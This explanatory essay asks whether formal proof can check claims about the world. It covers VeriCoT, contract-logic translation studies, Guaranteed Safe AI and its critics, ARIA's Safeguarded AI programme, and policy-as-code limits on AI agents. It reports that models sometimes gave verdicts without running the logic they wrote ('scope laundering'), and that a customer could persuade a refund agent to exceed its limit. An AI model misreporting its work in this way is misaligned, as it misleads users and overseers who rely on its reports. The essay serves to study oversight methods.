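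## Can formal proof check claims about the world?

The proof about Signal relies on a description of a processor, while an answer about medicine, law or policy relies on many descriptions of the world, which are usually less precise than a processor manual.

### Valid arguments and true premises

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. A proof assistant can check that an argument is valid, but not that its premises about the world are true, which is why the shopkeeper in the first section still had to count the bottles.

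Suppose that a chatbot tells a young man called Charlie that he qualified for a benefit in 2023. The answer relies on five premises: Charlie was born in 2005, he lived with Bob, Bob is his parent, no special rule excluded him, and anyone under 21 who lived with a parent qualified unless a special rule excluded them. In Lean:

```lean
theorem charlie_qualified {Person : Type} (charlie bob : Person)
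    (birthYear : Person → ℤ)
    (LivedWith ParentOf : Person → Person → Prop)
    (Excluded Qualified : Person → Prop)
    (h₁ : birthYear charlie = 2005)
    (h₂ : LivedWith charlie bob)
    (h₃ : ParentOf bob charlie)
    (h₄ : ¬ Excluded charlie)
    (h₅ : ∀ x y, 2023 - birthYear x < 21 → LivedWith x y →
      ParentOf y x → ¬ Excluded x → Qualified x) :
    Qualified charlie :=
  h₅ charlie bob (by omega) h₂ h₃ h₄
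```

The hypotheses `h₁` to `h₅` are the five premises. The proof applies the rule `h₅` to the other four, and `omega` confirms that 2023 − 2005 is less than 21. If Charlie had moved out in 2022, `h₂` would be false and he might not have qualified, but Lean would still accept the theorem because the argument would still be valid.

Suppose a caseworker considers each of the five premises at least 95% likely. Each then has at most a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5% = 25%. The chance that all five are true is at least 75%, and the conclusion is at least that likely because the argument is valid. This holds however the premises depend on one another. If they are independent and each is exactly 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The figure is higher if errors tend to occur together, for example because the caseworker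 opened the wrong file.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, but the proof doesn't guarantee it in that case. For instance, Charlie might have lived with his mother instead of Bob.

The formal proof removes doubt about the inference but not about the premises. To guarantee that the conclusion is at least 95% likely to be true, the caseworker would need to be 99% sure of each premise. With fifty premises, each 95% likely to be true, a valid proof guarantees no minimum probability above zero for the conclusion. Even if the premises were independent, all fifty would be true only about 8% of the time.

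### Translating ordinary answers into logic

Charlie's case extends an example in *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that checks a model's reasoning one step at a time. A language model translates each step into logic. Z3, an automatic solver, then looks for a situation in which everything the system has accepted so far is true and the step is false. If none exists, the step follows. If the step can't be true together with the accepted statements, Z3 reports a contradiction.

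Often a step neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them, because people leave out what seems obvious. The language model then proposes missing premises drawn from the question, a source document or common sense. For the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", it adds that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows. A second model call judges whether each added premise is acceptable, because the solver would accept even a false one, such as "the sky is purple".

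The example also shows how easily a translation can lose information. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the system would have found a contradiction with the premise about age. But that premise only sets an upper limit of 18, which a ten-year-old satisfies, so the solver should report that the step doesn't follow from the premises, not that it contradicts them. To find a contradiction, the system would need a premise that sets a lower limit above 15.

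Feng and colleagues tested the system on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. An answer passed if the system could translate every step and derive it from premises that don't contradict one another.

| Questions | Answers that passed | Correct among those that passed | Correct among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, logic puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ, biomedical research | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
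| SARA, tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

The pass rate is only a lower bound on the share of answers the system could translate, since a translated answer can still fail for lack of a premise. Passing was a good sign that an answer was correct on the puzzles, but it meant little on the biomedical questions, where about 80% of the answers that failed were also correct. "Correct" refers only to the final answer, so these figures don't measure how often the system approved bad reasoning.

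Seven of the eight authors work for Amazon Web Services. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon sells a check that uses this kind of translation as part of Bedrock, its AI service for businesses. So I would treat the figures as a vendor's claims until someone outside the company repeats the test.

Businesses may want to check a chatbot's answers against their own policies. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model first turns a policy document into variables and rules for a solver. If the model mistranslates a rule, the solver will check every later answer against the wrong rule.

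### What a contract leaves unsaid

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, tested such translation on real confidentiality agreements. Each example in their dataset pairs a passage with a claim and a label for whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The original labels reflected how people interpret contracts. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, 109 labels changed, 89 of them to "neither".

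In one example, a passage says that the recipient may use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". To conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement, a reader must assume that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. Many readers would accept the conclusion, but the passage doesn't state that assumption. A solver can show only that the argument needs it; whether a court would grant it is a legal question. Even the two annotators, who were applying strict logic, agreed on only 81% of the labels.

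The researchers had five models translate the passages and claims into logic. They then compared Z3's verdict on each translation with the verdict the same model gave when they told it to run the solver. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Z3's verdicts were right 74.5% of the time and the model's own were right 83.0% of the time. With the other four models, Z3's verdicts were right between 42% and 60% of the time, again less often than the models' own. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

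When Claude judged the text directly, it wrongly said that a claim followed in 20.3% of the examples. This fell to 8.9% when Claude translated the text and gave its own verdict, and to 3.9% with Z3. A lawyer who mainly wants to catch unsupported claims might prefer the solver despite its lower overall score.

Some translations probably never produced a verdict, since the researchers list faulty solver code among the three main causes of failure. The wrong verdicts they report account for only some of the examples Z3 failed to get right. If the rest failed because their translations didn't run, about 6% to 23% of the examples had no usable translation, depending on the model.

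All five models sometimes reported a verdict without running the logic they had written, and that verdict differed from Z3's. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". A reader who sees formulas followed by a conclusion may assume that a solver derived the conclusion from them. The remedy is to have software outside the model run the solver and report the result, as Lean harnesses do.

Someone also has to check the translations, and accuracy figures can overstate how well automatic checks work. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tests a method in which a model translates a formula into English and back, and a solver compares the new formula with the original. On one of four benchmarks, a majority vote of three models correctly judged 77% of the translations, but the average of its accuracy on good translations and its accuracy on bad ones was only 52%. Approving every translation would score 50%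 on this measure. On another benchmark, the same method reached 86%.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious proposal applies formal proof to what an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't show that none remains. They want developers of powerful systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

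For a self-driving car, the world model would cover other vehicles, pedestrians, the road and the weather. The specification would require the car to obey traffic laws and avoid collisions. The car would also need monitors that detect when an assumption of the world model no longer holds, and a backup system that then takes over with a smaller set of safety rules.

The guarantee is a valid argument with the world model among its premises. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty this adds. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and a thousand steps, this is about 37%. The formula requires the error rate to be at most ε at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If the errors can depend on one another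 in any way, the calculation from Charlie's case applies, and the guaranteed probability of safety over a thousand steps drops to zero.

The specification may be even harder to write than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, because people disagree about borderline cases. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can also depend on facts about the person who follows it. A developer could use something measurable instead, such as the number of complaints, but a system that optimises for few complaints might learn to discourage them.

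Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways around this. Developers can specify the behaviour of the whole system even when they can't specify each part. For example, nobody can define formally what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define. Developers can also choose rules stricter than safety requires, or have AI systems look for cases where two draft specifications conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, which is fair but doesn't make the statement easier to write.

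### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Removing all of that risk would reduce a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

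Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. A simulation of the body would also need to start from detailed measurements of a real one. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

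Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I find this last argument weak, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. A system could also predict the world well without anyone being able to write its knowledge down as a model that people can inspect.

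Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, gave a more practical reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He suggested that a DNA synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator, and that tampering with the machine would erase its keys. The proof would cover only the signature check and the hardware around it, not which sequences are safe. A committee would decide what to sign.

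This avoids simulating a body, but it gives up the claim that the output is harmless. The paper contains both kinds of proposal. Its examples include a medical diagnosis system whose world model is "a model of the human body", and Dickson's criticism applies to that. It also mentions machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and his points about biology don't apply to those.

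Omohundro also pointed out that engineers build bridges according to precise rules, and the bridges rarely collapse. Lean could certify that a design follows the rules. Another participant objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule and still fell. Omohundro agreed that current rules would not withstand powerful adversaries and said that proofs should cover every attack by a specified class of adversaries. But someone has to specify that class, and the theorem would not rule out attacks by adversaries outside it.

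Another objection is that proving a program harmless to other people's systems would require a description of everything the program might affect. For example, to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet, a programmer would need a description of that database.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a research programme in this area, Ammann lists the same question among the open problems.

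### What the research programme has delivered

That programme belongs to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme started in mid-2024 to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

ARIA has since changed course twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised models because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for that work went to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA then cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director,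 also thinks it is less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards.

By mid-2026, one of the existing teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified possible uses. It was still working with companies to develop and test those uses. ARIA doesn't seem to have announced a physical system that operates under a quantitative guarantee, although the programme runs until the end of 2027.

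The best precedent Ammann cites is about a decade old and concerns software. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's move to cybersecurity fits Dickson's prediction that guarantees about the physical world are a long way off, but ARIA says it made the move because AI is advancing quickly and security is urgent.

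### Rules, permissions and calculations

Formal checking is already useful for oversight where people can state a narrow rule exactly. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an AI agent's instructions and a company's policies into Cedar, a language for permission rules. One check rejects rules that have invalid syntax or contradict each other, and another assesses whether the rules reflect the original intent.

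Suppose a rule limits each refund an agent issues to $100. Software outside the agent can block a larger refund, even if a customer has persuaded the agent to issue it. But the rule doesn't determine whether the customer deserves a $90 refund, and unless it also limits the total, the agent could pay $100 five times.

Formal tools can also help people see what a set of permissions allows. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explain cloud access policies fluently but can't reason about them precisely enough. Their tool calculates which requests a policy allows and uses a language model to simplify the description. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest part of checking a policy change from 39% to 93%.

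A solver can also reveal that a rule is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, which looks for translations of the same medical-device requirement that aren't equivalent. For example, an alarm might have to sound "if the pressure is high or the flow is low for ten seconds". The alarm must sound as soon as the pressure is high if the ten seconds apply only to the flow, but it may wait if they apply to both. A solver can produce a case where the two readings differ, such as three seconds of high pressure, and an engineer can then decide which reading is right.

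Checks like these can support one part of a larger informal argument. Suppose a company argues that its refund agent is safe to use because no refund above $100 can go through, the logs are complete, staff respond to alerts within a day, fraud will resemble last year's, and insurance covers what remains. If each premise is 95% likely, the argument guarantees that its conclusion is at least 75% likely, and proving the first premise raises that lower bound to 80% at most. If the first premise were 70% likely and the others were each 99% likely, the same proof would raise the lower bound from 66% to as much as 96%.
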